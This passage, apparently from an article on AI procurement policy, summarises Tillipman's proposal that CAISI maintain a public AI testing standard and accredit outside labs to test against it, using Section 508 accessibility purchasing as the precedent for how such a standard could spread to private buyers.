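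A purchasing rule can change a whole market if its standard is public. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508, a law that requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many vendors found it cheaper to improve all their products than to make a separate version for the government, and other customers began asking for the same evidence of accessibility. AI developers could respond to a testing requirement in the same way, but private buyers would benefit little from a test if they could not see its standard.

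Tillipman therefore wants CAISI to maintain a public standard and accredit outside laboratories to test against it. The exact test questions and the details of threats would stay secret. CAISI would need more money and a firmer legal basis from Congress. Under the current order, a company that lost a contract because of an NSA designation could challenge the agency's published bidding terms, but probably not the classified test behind them.
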